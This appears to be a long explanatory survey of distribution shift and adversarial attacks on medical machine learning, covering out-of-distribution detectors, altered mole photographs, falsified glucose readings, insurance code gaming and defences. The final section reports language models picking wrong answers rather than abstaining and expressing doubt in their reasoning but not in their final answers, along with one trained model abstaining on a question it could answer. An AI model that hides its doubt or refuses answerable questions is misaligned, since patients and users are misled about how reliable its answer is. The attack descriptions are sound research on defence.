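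A group of patients that differs in only one field is hard to detect because hundreds of other fields vary too. Suppose a record has 588 unrelated fields, each with a standard deviation of one. The squared distance of a familiar patient from the average is then about 588, give or take 34. If a new group differs by three standard deviations in a single field, its squared distance rises by only 9, and a detector that uses this distance has an AUROC of about 57%. A detector that used only that field would reach 97%, but its designers would have to know in advance which field to choose. Real fields overlap, since many describe the same measurement over different periods, so such a group is usually easier to detect than in this example.

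The age split is also an unfair test. Patients over 70 counted as familiar and younger ones as unfamiliar, but someone aged 69 may be medically almost identical to someone aged 71. An AUROC near 50% may be appropriate for patients that similar.

A detector can also correctly flag a patient as coming from elsewhere when the prediction is still good. In the earlier study, Ulmer and colleagues plotted the two databases together and found that they formed almost separate clouds of points. Yet the ensembles trained on one database and tested on the other predicted death with an AUROC of at least 87%. A hospital that abstained on every patient from an unfamiliar database would have discarded useful predictions.

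### Every field is normal, but the record is impossible

The simplest protection against bad records is a range check, which rejects any value outside set limits. It examines one field at a time, so it can't detect values that are each normal but never occur together. *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority* describes this risk in clinical prediction, where a new case may differ from the training data only in a subtle combination of variables, while the model's prediction looks routine.

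Checking the range of each measurement separately can miss an impossible blood pressure record. Systolic pressure is the highest pressure during a heartbeat and diastolic pressure is the lowest, so the diastolic reading can't be above the systolic one. Suppose systolic pressure has an average of 120 and a standard deviation of 20, and diastolic pressure has an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 12. A range check that allows two standard deviations on either side of the average accepts systolic values from 80 to 160 and diastolic values from 46 to 94. It therefore accepts an impossible record with a systolic pressure of 90 and a diastolic pressure of 91.

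In standard deviations from the average, these readings are s = −1.5 and t = 1.75. If we ignore the link between the two fields, the squared distance is

s² + t² = 2.25 + 3.06 = 5.31

which is inside the 95% cut-off of 5.99 for two fields. But the two pressures usually rise and fall together. If their correlation is 0.8, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

(s² + t² − 1.6st) / 0.36 = 26.4

and only about 1 in 550,000 familiar patients would be that far out. The values haven't changed, but the second calculation takes into account that a low systolic pressure makes a high diastolic pressure very unlikely.

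An autoencoder can also detect this problem. If it must compress both pressures into one number, the best choice is the average of s and t, which is 0.125. It would rebuild the record as roughly 122 over 72, far from the 90 over 91 that someone entered. It would rebuild a patient with 160 over 94 exactly, because both readings are two standard deviations above average.

The classifier may give the impossible record an ordinary risk estimate. Suppose its logit for death is −2 − 0.5s − 0.5t, where s and t are systolic and diastolic pressure relative to the average, so lower pressure means higher risk. The model gives an average patient a 12% risk. In the impossible record, the low systolic and high diastolic values nearly cancel, and the model returns 11%.

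A written rule that diastolic pressure must be lower than systolic would catch this record. But 588 fields form 172,578 pairs, and most pairs have no such rule. A statistical check covers all the pairs at once, but it can't distinguish an impossible record from that of a real patient with a very rare combination of values.

### Missing values, units and codes

Unlike photographs, most medical records have gaps. Ulmer and colleagues filled them with averages from the training data, a common method that makes a patient look more typical. A record with no measurements would be filled entirely with averages, and the distance check would rate it as the most familiar patient possible. Ulmer and colleagues partly avoided this by including the number of measurements as a field, since a count of zero can itself be unusual. Azizmalayeri and colleagues removed patients with missing values, so their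 results don't show how well the detectors work on records with gaps.

Changing the units of a measurement multiplies the recorded value by a constant. Laboratories report creatinine, a measure of kidney function, in either milligrams per decilitre or micromoles per litre, and the second number is about 88 times the first. A range check would catch a creatinine value in the wrong units, but it may miss a weight in pounds, which is only 2.2 times the weight in kilograms. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues multiplied one random field at a time in eICU, a dataset of intensive-care records, methods varied greatly in how well they detected the altered records.

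| Detector | × 10 | × 100 | × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 80.5% | 88.4% | 90.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance, ResNet | 74.4% | 88.9% | 91.3% |
| Softmax confidence, plain network | 40.5% | 27.1% | 14.2% |
| Softmax confidence, transformer | 50.9% | 55.8% | 71.3% |

Even the better methods had some trouble with errors of a factor of ten, and most unit errors in weight or temperature are much smaller. Softmax confidence on a plain network got worse as the error grew, as in the ensemble example.

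Mismatched medical codes can give a model wrong inputs that look normal. Suppose a model has a yes-or-no field for diabetes, and a new hospital uses a different code for the disease. If the software ignores codes it doesn't recognise, the field will be set to "no", the most common value. Such mismatches are frequent. When researchers moved a model to another health system in *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025), over 20% of the medical codes didn't match. After they aligned the codes, the model needed only a handful of local examples to predict new diagnoses better than the alternatives they tested.

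The meaning of a label can change too. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Robustness to Dataset Shift* gives the example of a model trained to predict type 2 diabetes and then tested on the label "diabetes", which may include type 1. The lecture notes don't measure the effect, but a hypothetical case illustrates it. If a tenth of the patients with the label have type 1 and the model misses all of them, it can find at most 90% of the labelled patients, even if it detects type 2 perfectly. A detector that checks only the inputs can't detect a change in the label's definition.

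Matching the column names doesn't solve these problems. *When Validation Fails* (2025) tested a model that predicts blood pressure on data from other hospitals. Even when the researchers used only measurements that both databases had, so that they didn't have to fill gaps, the model's R² was −0.115, which means its predictions were worse than always giving the average. The paper attributes this to differences in patients, laboratory reference ranges, medication codes and how often staff record vital signs. The same field can also carry different information in two hospitals, because staff may take a manual reading when they are worried about a patient, while a machine takes readings regardless.

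### Do foundation models avoid the problem?

A foundation model is a large model trained once on broad data and then reused for many tasks. For hospital records, this might help if the broad data included more kinds of patient. So far, the results are mixed. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports that such models routinely lose substantial performance when moved between institutions.

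*Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift* (2026) compared training methods on a hospital left out of the training data. One method trained the model to fill in hidden parts of the records, which let it learn from more data but made it no more robust on the new hospital. Another method discouraged the model from keeping information that identifies the hospital. Compared with standard training, it raised the AUROC by 2.3 percentage points and cut the calibration error by 29%.

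Another kind of foundation model works on any table. The user gives it labelled rows, called the context, and a new row, and it predicts the new row's label without more training. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine of these models on three tables. One task was to predict which children had high blood lead levels, where the familiar and unfamiliar children came from households at different levels of poverty. The reported loss of AUROC on unfamiliar groups ranged from 0.3 to 6 percentage points, with the largest losses on the lead table. These losses are fairly small, but AUROC measures only how well a model ranks people, and the researchers didn't test whether the predicted probabilities were still accurate.

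Confidence may be a poor guide in these models because it can fall more when a row comes from a new source than when it belongs to an unknown class. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, distinguished rows of a known class that come from a new source from rows of an unknown class. On a table of gestures, the median confidence of TabPFN, a widely used model, was 98% for known classes from familiar sources, 51% for known classes from new sources, and 76% for an unknown class. A confidence threshold would therefore have rejected many rows that the model could classify and accepted many that it couldn't, and the AUROC was only 17.7%. Scoring rows by their distance to the context did much better on that table, with an AUROC of 86.7%, but it also tended to flag rows from new sources.

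One remedy is to leave some sources out of the context and score the rows from those sources. This shows how a known class from a new source usually looks, so the detector can allow for it. A hospital group could do the same by leaving out one hospital at a time. Across 14 tables, the method did better than 16 other detectors, and it beat a nearest-neighbour method tuned for the task by 7.4 percentage points of AUROC. The tests weren't specifically about medicine, though, and the proof behind the method assumes that new sources resemble the ones left out. A children's hospital wouldn't meet that assumption if all the others treated adults.

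Wu and colleagues also replaced the familiar rows in the usual detector test with rows of the same classes from new sources, which lowered the AUROC of eight detectors by 5 to 16 points. A test that draws its familiar patients from the training hospitals may therefore underestimate false alarms at a new hospital.

### Showing people how familiar an input is

Even a good detector helps only if people respond sensibly to its warnings. Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021) tested how members of the public respond in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*. Their three health models took images, sounds and movements as input instead of tables, but the question of how to present a warning is the same.

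All three models did worse on data from other collections. A skin classifier's accuracy fell from 92% to 74%, and a lung-sound classifier's fell from 79% to 2% on recordings from a different stethoscope. The skin classifier also labelled every photograph of a face as a vascular lesion, a growth of blood vessels.

The researchers turned the output of an OOD detector into a "confidence score" from 0 to 100. It measures how familiar an input is, not how likely the diagnosis is to be right. They set the scale so that 95% of familiar inputs would score at least 90. Then they showed 192 people made-up cases, with and without the score, and told them the models were 90% accurate. Each person saw 24 cases and said how much they trusted the result and whether they would base a medical decision on it.

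Participants trusted results more when the score was higher. The effect on trust was medium-sized, with a correlation of 0.39, where 0 means no effect and 1 is the maximum, and the effect on medical decisions was smaller, at 0.18. They also became fairly good at guessing which inputs would score highly, especially with images, which are easier to understand than a chart of movements.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that the participants knew the data wasn't theirs and that nothing depended on their answers. The cases also paired low scores with unfamiliar inputs and high scores with familiar ones, so the study doesn't show what happens when the score is wrong.

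That could be a serious problem with the new stethoscope. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar recordings, the Mahalanobis detector flagged only 46% of the new stethoscope's recordings, so the other 54% would have scored at least 90. The classifier was right about only 2% of all the recordings from that stethoscope, so at least 96% of its answers with those high scores would have been wrong. The people in the study would probably have trusted those answers more because of the scores.

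## How attackers use the gaps: spam, insurance claims and glucose readings

The patients and recordings in the previous section were unfamiliar by accident, but an attacker can seek out unfamiliar inputs. Their rarity in normal use then no longer limits the number of mistakes. Suppose a spam filter is wrong in a region that contains one in 100,000 genuine emails. Those mistakes are too rare to affect its test score, but a spammer who finds the region can send 100,000 emails from it, and the filter will misclassify them all. *Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (McDaniel, Papernot and Celik, 2016) explains that a model's security depends on its worst-case performance rather than the average performance that accuracy measures.

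### The space between two boundaries

McDaniel and colleagues picture every possible email as a point on a chart, with a curve separating spam from legitimate email. Training gives the filter its own curve, which matches the true one wherever there were training emails but can stray from it elsewhere. The filter mislabels any email that lies between the two curves. The researchers don't consider such a filter faulty, because it labels all the training emails correctly and nobody could do better without more examples or other information.

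A hypothetical spam filter adds 2 points for each sales phrase, subtracts 0.5 for each word typical of personal email, and blocks any message that scores above 3. In the training data, every spam message has at least three sales phrases and at most four personal words, so it scores at least 4. No legitimate message has more than one sales phrase, so none scores above 2, and the filter classifies every training message correctly.

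A new spam message with four sales phrases and two personal words scores 7, and the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds ten personal words, the score drops to 2 and the message gets through, although any reader would still recognise it as spam. The training data had no messages with both many sales phrases and many personal words. A filter that ignored personal words and blocked every message with three or more sales phrases would have fitted the same data equally well, and it would have blocked the altered message.

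Spammers can get past a filter without knowing its scoring formula by varying the wording, typography and sender's address and keeping whatever gets through. In 2016, McDaniel and colleagues described this as common practice. Keeping the model secret also offers only limited protection. Papernot explains that an attacker who can see a model's answers can train a copy and look for mistakes there, because different models share many of the same mistakes.

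Developers can add the new spam to the training data, but then the spammers look for another gap. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that it matters a great deal which side has to commit first. Developers can collect examples of a trick that spammers have already settled on and train the filter to recognise them, but if the developers have to settle on a filter first, it has to withstand every trick anyone might try.

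### Altered moles and billing codes

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, examined how similar attacks might work in medicine. They had attacked three accurate medical image classifiers. In their example, a classifier correctly classified a mole as benign with over 99% confidence. After they changed the pixels slightly, it classified the mole as malignant with 100% confidence, even though the two photographs look the same to a person.

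The changes look like random noise, but actual random noise would almost never have this effect. A simplified classifier shows why. Suppose an image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, and the logit gap between malignant and benign rises or falls by 0.5 for each unit of change in any of them. The gap starts at −5, which means benign with 99.3% confidence. Changing every number by 0.01 in whichever direction favours malignant raises the gap by

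3,072 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 15.4

and the classifier now returns malignant with 99.997% confidence. If the direction of each change is random, most of the changes cancel out. The gap then typically moves by only

√3,072 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.28

and the answer is still benign, with about 99% confidence. Testing the classifier on noisy photographs would therefore give no warning of the attack.

Some alterations are much simpler. Rotating a photograph to a particular angle can change a network's answer, and a dermatologist could innocently have held the camera at that angle.

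If an insurer paid for removing a mole only when a classifier called it melanoma, a fraudster might want a harmless mole to look malignant. Finlayson and colleagues expect that fraudsters would start by submitting photographs of other patients' moles, and would alter images only if insurers began checking whose mole it was. Borderline moles would be the safest to alter, because even experts may not be able to say whether they are cancerous, so a reviewer would have trouble proving the classifier wrong.

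Insurance claims can be manipulated in a similar way. American doctors claim payment by submitting codes for diagnoses and treatments, and insurers increasingly use machine learning to look for fraud. Finlayson and colleagues found that the Endocrine Society's website advised doctors not to submit the code for metabolic syndrome when treating patients with obesity, because insurers would probably refuse the claim. It recommended submitting codes for the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure, instead.

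Every code in the revised claim may be true, so a check for false statements wouldn't catch it. The gap is between what the insurer intends to pay for and what its software tests. Upcoding, or billing for a more expensive service than the patient received, is plainly dishonest, and Finlayson and colleagues call it rampant. They worry that billing departments could automate the search for codes that pay well without triggering a fraud detector.

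### False glucose readings

People with diabetes can wear a monitor that sends a glucose reading to a phone app every few minutes. Some apps predict the patient's future glucose and recommend a dose of insulin, and too much insulin can kill. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) tests what could happen if someone changed the readings before they reached the app.

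The researchers used eight weeks of stored data from each of six patients and a published neural network that predicts glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead. A search program altered only the monitor's readings, keeping them above the threshold for high glucose (125 mg/dL for a fasting patient, 180 mg/dL after a meal) and no higher than 499 mg/dL, the highest value in the data. An attack succeeded if the network predicted high glucose for a patient whose glucose was actually normal or low.

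| True glucose | Situation | Success rate, most resistant patient | Success rate, most vulnerable patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Fasting | 67.4% | 100% |
| Normal | After a meal | 44.2% | 97.9% |
| Low | Fasting | 72.4% | 100% |
| Low | After a meal | 28.0% | 100% |

The attacks on patients with low glucose are the most dangerous, because extra insulin would lower it further.

We can learn little about gaps in the network's training from these success rates, because the altered readings were themselves high and even a perfect forecaster would often have predicted high glucose from them. Like the false weight in the patient model, the altered readings resemble accurate data from a different patient, and the network can't check whether they are true.

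The researchers assumed that an attacker could use a known weakness in Bluetooth, and did not break into a device themselves. They chose a published network because the one in the commercial app is secret. They also reviewed 20 of the 521 devices with machine learning that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved by late 2022. Over 80% of the manufacturers either gave no information about how they had assessed security risks or used methods that the researchers considered inadequate. Even manufacturers that considered security rarely looked at the sensors and cameras that supply the data.

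### Laboratory results and real incidents

Some of these attacks are routine, and others have only happened in experiments or exist only as proposals.

| Attack | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Rewriting spam to pass a filter | Common in real use |
| Cropping or refilming a pay-per-view broadcast to avoid copyright detection | Seen in real use |
| Upcoding insurance claims | Common in real use, whether or not a model checks the claims |
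| Altering a photograph of a mole | Experiment on stored images |
| Altering glucose readings | Experiment on stored readings |
| Rewording a patient's notes to lower a predicted risk of opioid abuse | Hypothetical |

In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care. In 2024, Elnawawy and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a real attack on a glucose management system. Such attacks may still have happened, since a successful one might look like an ordinary wrong diagnosis.

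Attackers certainly have a financial motive. *SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on medical AI, cites a US case in which prosecutors charged 193 people, including 76 doctors and other medical professionals, over fraud that caused $1.6 billion in losses. The case is evidence of ordinary fraud. It doesn't establish that anyone fooled a classifier, and fraudsters don't need to alter images if an insurer will pay for services that never took place.

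Chang and colleagues suggest that some patients might also want to deceive a model, either to hide a stigmatized condition or to appear sicker and move up a waiting list for surgery. Patients could have either motive for deceiving the model in Papernot's 2019 talk, which classifies them as diabetic, anorexic or healthy. But only 2% of the security research in the survey covered disease risk prediction, compared with 41% for diagnosis from images, so we know much less about attacks on models like Papernot's.

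### Missing data or real patterns?

If adversarial regions exist because training data is missing, more data should shrink them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that many adversarial examples arise instead because a network uses any pattern that helps it predict the label, including faint ones that people can't see. A tiny change to the image can reverse a faint pattern.

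To apply their definition, let y be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and let f(x) measure the strength of some pattern in image x, scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The pattern is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero after an attacker makes the most damaging allowed change to each image.

Suppose the average is 0.9 for ear shape and 0.3 for a fine texture in the fur. If the allowed change can shift the measure of ear shape by 0.1 and that of texture by 0.5, an attack can lower the averages to 0.8 and −0.2. Ear shape still indicates the right animal, but texture now indicates the wrong one.

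To test whether real networks rely on such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each CIFAR-10 training photograph until a network put it in a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it with that class. Nearly all the labels now looked wrong to a person. For example, a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

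In a harder version, images of each class always received the same wrong label, so relying on the visible shapes would consistently give the wrong answer. The new network still got 43.7% right. If the alterations had been meaningless quirks of the first network, the second could not have learned to recognise real cats from them.

McDaniel and colleagues' chart still describes the result, since an altered dog labeled "cat" is on the wrong side of the network's boundary. But more photographs of the same kind wouldn't necessarily fix the error. The faint pattern does help to tell cats from dogs, so training on more photographs may make the network rely on it more.

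Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial examples may have other causes. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how many do in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They attacked one network, then showed the altered images to four others that differed only in their random starting weights. An alteration that uses a real pattern in the data should affect the other networks too, so one that affects only the first is more likely to be a blind spot of that network, which the researchers call a bug.

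The table shows what share of successful attacks on a CIFAR-10 network moved the other networks' average answer less than a tenth as far as a real change of class would.

| Largest change to any pixel value, out of 255 | Share that look like bugs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% |
| 3 | 39.6% |
| 5 | 14.5% |
| 8 | 0.2% |

So both explanations are partly right, and which one matters more depends on the size of the change. Most successful attacks that made very small changes exploited a blind spot in one network, while nearly all those that made larger changes used patterns the networks shared.

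Bugs are also easier to undo. Crawford and colleagues made images designed to fool one network but not the others, then applied small rotations, crops and colour changes. About 86% went back to the correct label, whereas images from an ordinary attack kept the attacker's label 95% of the time.

The test assumes that networks with different starting weights learn the same patterns, but the researchers say this may not hold for every design or dataset. They ran it on small photographs and house numbers, so the proportions may be different for medical records.

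### Attacks that don't need to be invisible

Gilmer and colleagues argue that researchers working on defences have concentrated on changes too small to notice, without explaining why a real attacker would need them. A change has to be unnoticeable only if someone can compare the altered input with the original, and an insurer who receives a single photograph of a mole has no original to compare it with.

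They sort attacks by what the attacker has to preserve. The examples in the first, third and last rows are additions to theirs.

| What the attacker must preserve | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact appearance of the original | A scan that a doctor has already seen |
| The content of the original | A boxing match that people still want to watch |
| The appearance of a normal input | A glucose reading that a patient finds plausible |
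| A message or function | Spam that still advertises a product |
| Nothing | A noise played to a voice assistant in an empty house |

People watching an illegal broadcast want the attacker to succeed and will accept a cropped picture. The changes can therefore be obvious, as long as they keep the copyright detector from recognizing the broadcast.

An attacker who doesn't have to preserve an original input can start with one that belongs to none of the model's classes. *Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019) compared this approach with making small changes to familiar images, using 11 networks trained on three image collections. The table gives the average confidence of CIFAR-10 networks when the attacker's target class was "cat".

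| Image | Average confidence |
|---|---|
| Familiar, unaltered | 99% |
| Familiar, altered | 100% |
| Unfamiliar, unaltered | 53% |
| Unfamiliar, altered | 100% |

Classifier confidence was somewhat useful for spotting unfamiliar images, but not after the images had been altered. Two out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, among the best at the time, caught nearly 85% of the unaltered images but missed up to 99.8% of the altered ones. A hospital therefore can't use a detector's AUROC or FPR95 on ordinary unfamiliar images to judge how well the detector would resist an attack.

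Sehwag and colleagues also fooled a commercial service that screens images for unwanted content, and used physical signs to fool traffic sign classifiers. These were demonstrations by researchers, but they were closer to real use than tests on stored images.

The static and patterns that Nguyen and colleagues evolved to fool image classifiers also belong to this group. A person would spot such an image at once, so this attack works only where nobody checks the images.

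### Refusing low-confidence answers

The easiest defence is to withhold any answer below a chosen confidence. An attacker can get past it by making a larger change, as with the false weight. In the simplified mole classifier, changing each number by about 0.0033 brings the answer to 50–50, and changing each by about 0.0062 brings it to 99% confidence in malignant. A 99% threshold therefore nearly doubles the change an attacker needs, but even the larger change averages less than two of the 255 steps between black and white, which nobody would notice.

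Raising the confidence threshold also burdens honest patients. McDaniel and colleagues note that requiring higher confidence makes a model less accurate, and a clinic with a 99% threshold would have to send every genuine case below it to a doctor. The threshold would still stop almost none of the altered unfamiliar images that receive an average confidence of 100%.

### Checking inputs before answering

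Papernot suggests borrowing from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1970s principles for secure computer systems. One is the fail-safe default, refusing access unless there is a reason to allow it. Classifiers normally do the opposite and return an answer for every input they can process. With admission control, the system runs the model in isolation, checks the input and answer together, and releases the answer only if the pair passes the check.

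An insulin app could, for example, refuse to recommend more than a fixed dose, whatever the network predicts. It could also ask for a finger-prick reading before any unusually large dose, since the glucose study assumed an attacker couldn't alter finger-prick readings. This would stop many of the worst attacks, but patients whose glucose really was high would have to wait a little longer for insulin.

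Someone has to decide in advance which inputs and answers are acceptable. Papernot calls this an open problem, because it is hard to turn "make correct predictions on all valid inputs" into an exact rule. A rule that rejects implausible values also can't stop an attacker who uses plausible ones, as the attackers in the glucose study did.

Finlayson and colleagues suggest checking where the data came from instead. When a camera takes a photograph, it could calculate and store a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. If the hash no longer matches when the photograph reaches the classifier, someone has altered the file. This would catch even an invisible change to one pixel, and it doesn't depend on how the classifier works.

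For a glucose monitor, the hash would also need a secret key, or an attacker who could change the reading could calculate a new hash. A hash would not detect a photograph of the wrong patient's mole, a photograph taken at a misleading angle or a false weight reported by the patient. Hospitals would also have to store the hashes securely, and Finlayson and colleagues say medical computer systems are notoriously difficult to update.

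### Training on attacks

Adversarial training replaces the usual average loss with the average of

max L(x + δ)

where L is the loss, x is a training image and δ is any change within a chosen limit. At each step, the algorithm looks for the most damaging change it can find and teaches the network to give the right answer anyway. Crawford and colleagues measured the effect on a CIFAR-10 network.

| Largest change allowed, out of 255 | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training |
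|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 87.8% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 83.2% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 61.6% |
| 16 | 0.7% | 14.2% |

Adversarial training protects against small changes far better than ordinary training does, but it raises the error rate on unaltered photographs from 5.9% to 12.2%. If every mistake is equally bad and all attacks change pixels by at most 8, it improves overall accuracy only when more than about 9% of the images are attacks. A clinic that expects very few attacks would have reason to use it only if it considered a successful attack much worse than an ordinary mistake.

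The protection also depends on where the attacker starts. Sehwag and colleagues found that attacks on networks with this kind of training succeeded up to four times as often when they began with unfamiliar images. Adding a few altered unfamiliar images to the training helped, even against collections the researchers had left out of it.

### Asking a person to check

A person can stop many attacks that fool a classifier, such as a picture of static that the classifier labels "cat" or spam padded with friendly words. But people can't see tiny changes to pixels, and they can't settle the diagnosis of a borderline mole by looking at the photograph again.

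Glucose readings are harder to review because a false reading of 190 mg/dL after lunch may seem plausible to the patient. Elnawawy and colleagues also point out that patients use some devices at home without medical supervision, and that a doctor in an emergency may not know what is normal for the patient.

Review also takes time. A monitor that reports every five minutes produces 288 readings a day, so a detector that flags 5% of genuine readings would give the patient about 14 false alarms a day. The patient may stop paying attention to alarms before a real attack happens.

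### Detectors and attackers who adapt

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner showed that many proposed detectors of adversarial examples failed once attackers adapted to them. More recent work on medical data has made detectors better at catching fixed attacks, but has not settled whether they can withstand attackers who adapt.

In *Learning from the Good Ones*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2025) trained detectors to recognise altered glucose readings from 12 patients. Some patients' genuine glucose was often too high or too low, which made false readings look normal. They therefore trained the detectors only on the three patients whose data was hardest to attack. This raised recall, the share of altered readings that a detector catches, by up to 27.5% compared with training on all 12.

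In *ROAST*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026) extended the method to predictions of death and sepsis in hospital. They also added altered readings to the training data. Recall for the more vulnerable patients rose from 65% to 71%, averaged over three datasets, four attacks and five detectors.

That still leaves 29% of the altered readings undetected, and even 71% is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers set most of the detectors to treat about half of the training data as abnormal. A detector that flagged half of all readings at random would catch 50% of the altered ones. A detector with the researchers' settings that had learned only from genuine readings would also flag about half of any new genuine readings like them, or about 144 a day for a glucose monitor. Under one type of attack, the new method also lowered the share of one detector's alarms that were correct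 from 60% to 39%.

None of the attackers in the 2026 tests knew about the detector or tried to avoid it. Elnawawy and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about it could look for readings that fool both the prediction model and the detector, and they leave that test to future work.

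## Language models asked medical questions with no correct option

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using softmax to choose each one. Unlike an ordinary classifier, it isn't limited to a fixed list of diagnoses, so it can write "none of these" or "I don't know". But models released in 2026 still often pick a wrong answer when the right one isn't among the options.

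*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested four models on exam questions from MedQA (US medical licensing exams) and MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams). A program deleted the correct option from each question and added "None of the other answers is correct". The instructions told the models that this option might appear and to choose it if it fitted best. The table gives the share of questions each model got wrong.

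| Model | MedQA, original | MedQA, answer removed | MedMCQA, original | MedMCQA, answer removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.7% | 15.7% | 18.0% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 14.3% | 10.0% | 40.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 8.0% | 9.3% | 13.5% | 30.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.7% | 7.7% | 12.5% | 25.0% |

Lack of medical knowledge can't explain all of these errors. GPT-5.5 got 10% of the original MedMCQA questions wrong. Even if it failed on all of those again after the change, about three quarters of its errors would still be on questions it had originally answered correctly.

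Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, tested this directly with mathematics questions, where it is easier to be sure that the remaining options are wrong. They removed the correct option and told the models to abstain if no option was valid. GPT-5 still chose a wrong option on 10.2% of the questions it had answered correctly three times out of three in their original form, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 19.4% of its own such questions.

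When the instructions warned that there might be no valid option, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option on 9.1% of the questions it had reliably solved. That rose to 31.2% when the instructions mentioned only the penalty for wrong answers. A patient who asks which of three diseases they have is unlikely to add such a warning.

### The "none of the other answers" experiment

A year earlier, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a similar test in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* to find out whether language models reason through medical questions or recognise familiar patterns. They sampled 100 MedQA questions, replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", and kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice. Six models answered both versions, with instructions to reason step by step first.

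| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, altered | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | 85% to 93% | 49% to 62% | 26 to 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

Accuracy fell least for the first two, which are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The sizes of the drops are uncertain because there were only 68 questions. For DeepSeek-R1, the 95% confidence interval is about 3 to 19 points.

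Bedi and colleagues argue that both versions require the same clinical reasoning, so a model that reasons should do equally well on each. They conclude that a model whose accuracy drops from about 80% to 42% after such a change would be unreliable in a clinic, where unfamiliar cases are common.

### Does the fall show a lack of reasoning?

Removing the correct option adds a step to the reasoning. Suppose a model rates four treatments at 9, 6, 3 and 2 out of 10. In the original question, it only has to pick the highest. Without the top treatment, it also has to decide whether a 6 is good enough, and a model can rank treatments well but misjudge which ones are acceptable. Sometimes the second-best treatment is acceptable, so the clinician had to check the questions, and almost a third were removed. Afrasyab's program altered MedQA questions automatically, so some of the answers counted as wrong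 in the first table may be defensible.

A model may also have learned that "none of the above" is rarely correct. As a hypothetical example, suppose it is the right answer to 10% of the training questions that offer it, so the odds are 1 to 9. If the model's reasoning about a new question favours "none" by 4 to 1, the combined odds are

4 × (1/9) = 0.44

which is a probability of 31%. The model would then choose a listed disease even though its reasoning pointed the other way. This would be a case of distribution shift, because "none" was correct in every altered question. A program that always chose it would have scored 100%.

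A fairer test would also include questions where the "none" option is wrong, since a model can be too cautious. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained to abstain that chose "I Don't Know" when asked what a vaccine vial monitor indicates. The paper presents this as a success, although one of the listed answers was correct.

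But independent evidence suggests that models do use patterns in the options. In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) showed three leading models the four options without the questions. The models typically got 40% to 50% right, compared with 25% for guessing, so the correct option must often have looked different from the others. Replacing the correct option removes that clue, and across 11 models it lowered accuracy more than any other change the researchers tried, including removing the option labels and asking for the wrong answers instead of the right one.

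Bedi and colleagues didn't give the altered questions to doctors, so we can't tell how much harder they are for people. They also acknowledge that they didn't test models that had extra training or could look things up.

### Questions that can't be answered as asked

A test that offers "None of the other answers" still gives the model a list of options, which patients' questions usually don't include. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing over 35,000 questions that models should abstain from answering. Some have no known answer, while others rest on a false assumption, depend on personal opinion or lack a necessary fact.

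One example question is how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. A 10 kg dog would need 50 mg and a 30 kg dog 150 mg, so any single number is a guess without the dog's weight. A model could abstain by asking for the weight, pointing out that it is missing, or saying "I don't know".

The share of such questions that models declined to answer ranged from nearly 100% on one set with unknown answers to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones.

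Training models to reason made them abstain less. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. Giving the reasoning models more time generally raised their accuracy on answerable questions, but their abstention stayed the same or got worse. When a question lacked a necessary fact, the models often invented it. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but not in their final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports internal signs in reasoning models that a problem is unsolvable, even when the models go on to answer it.

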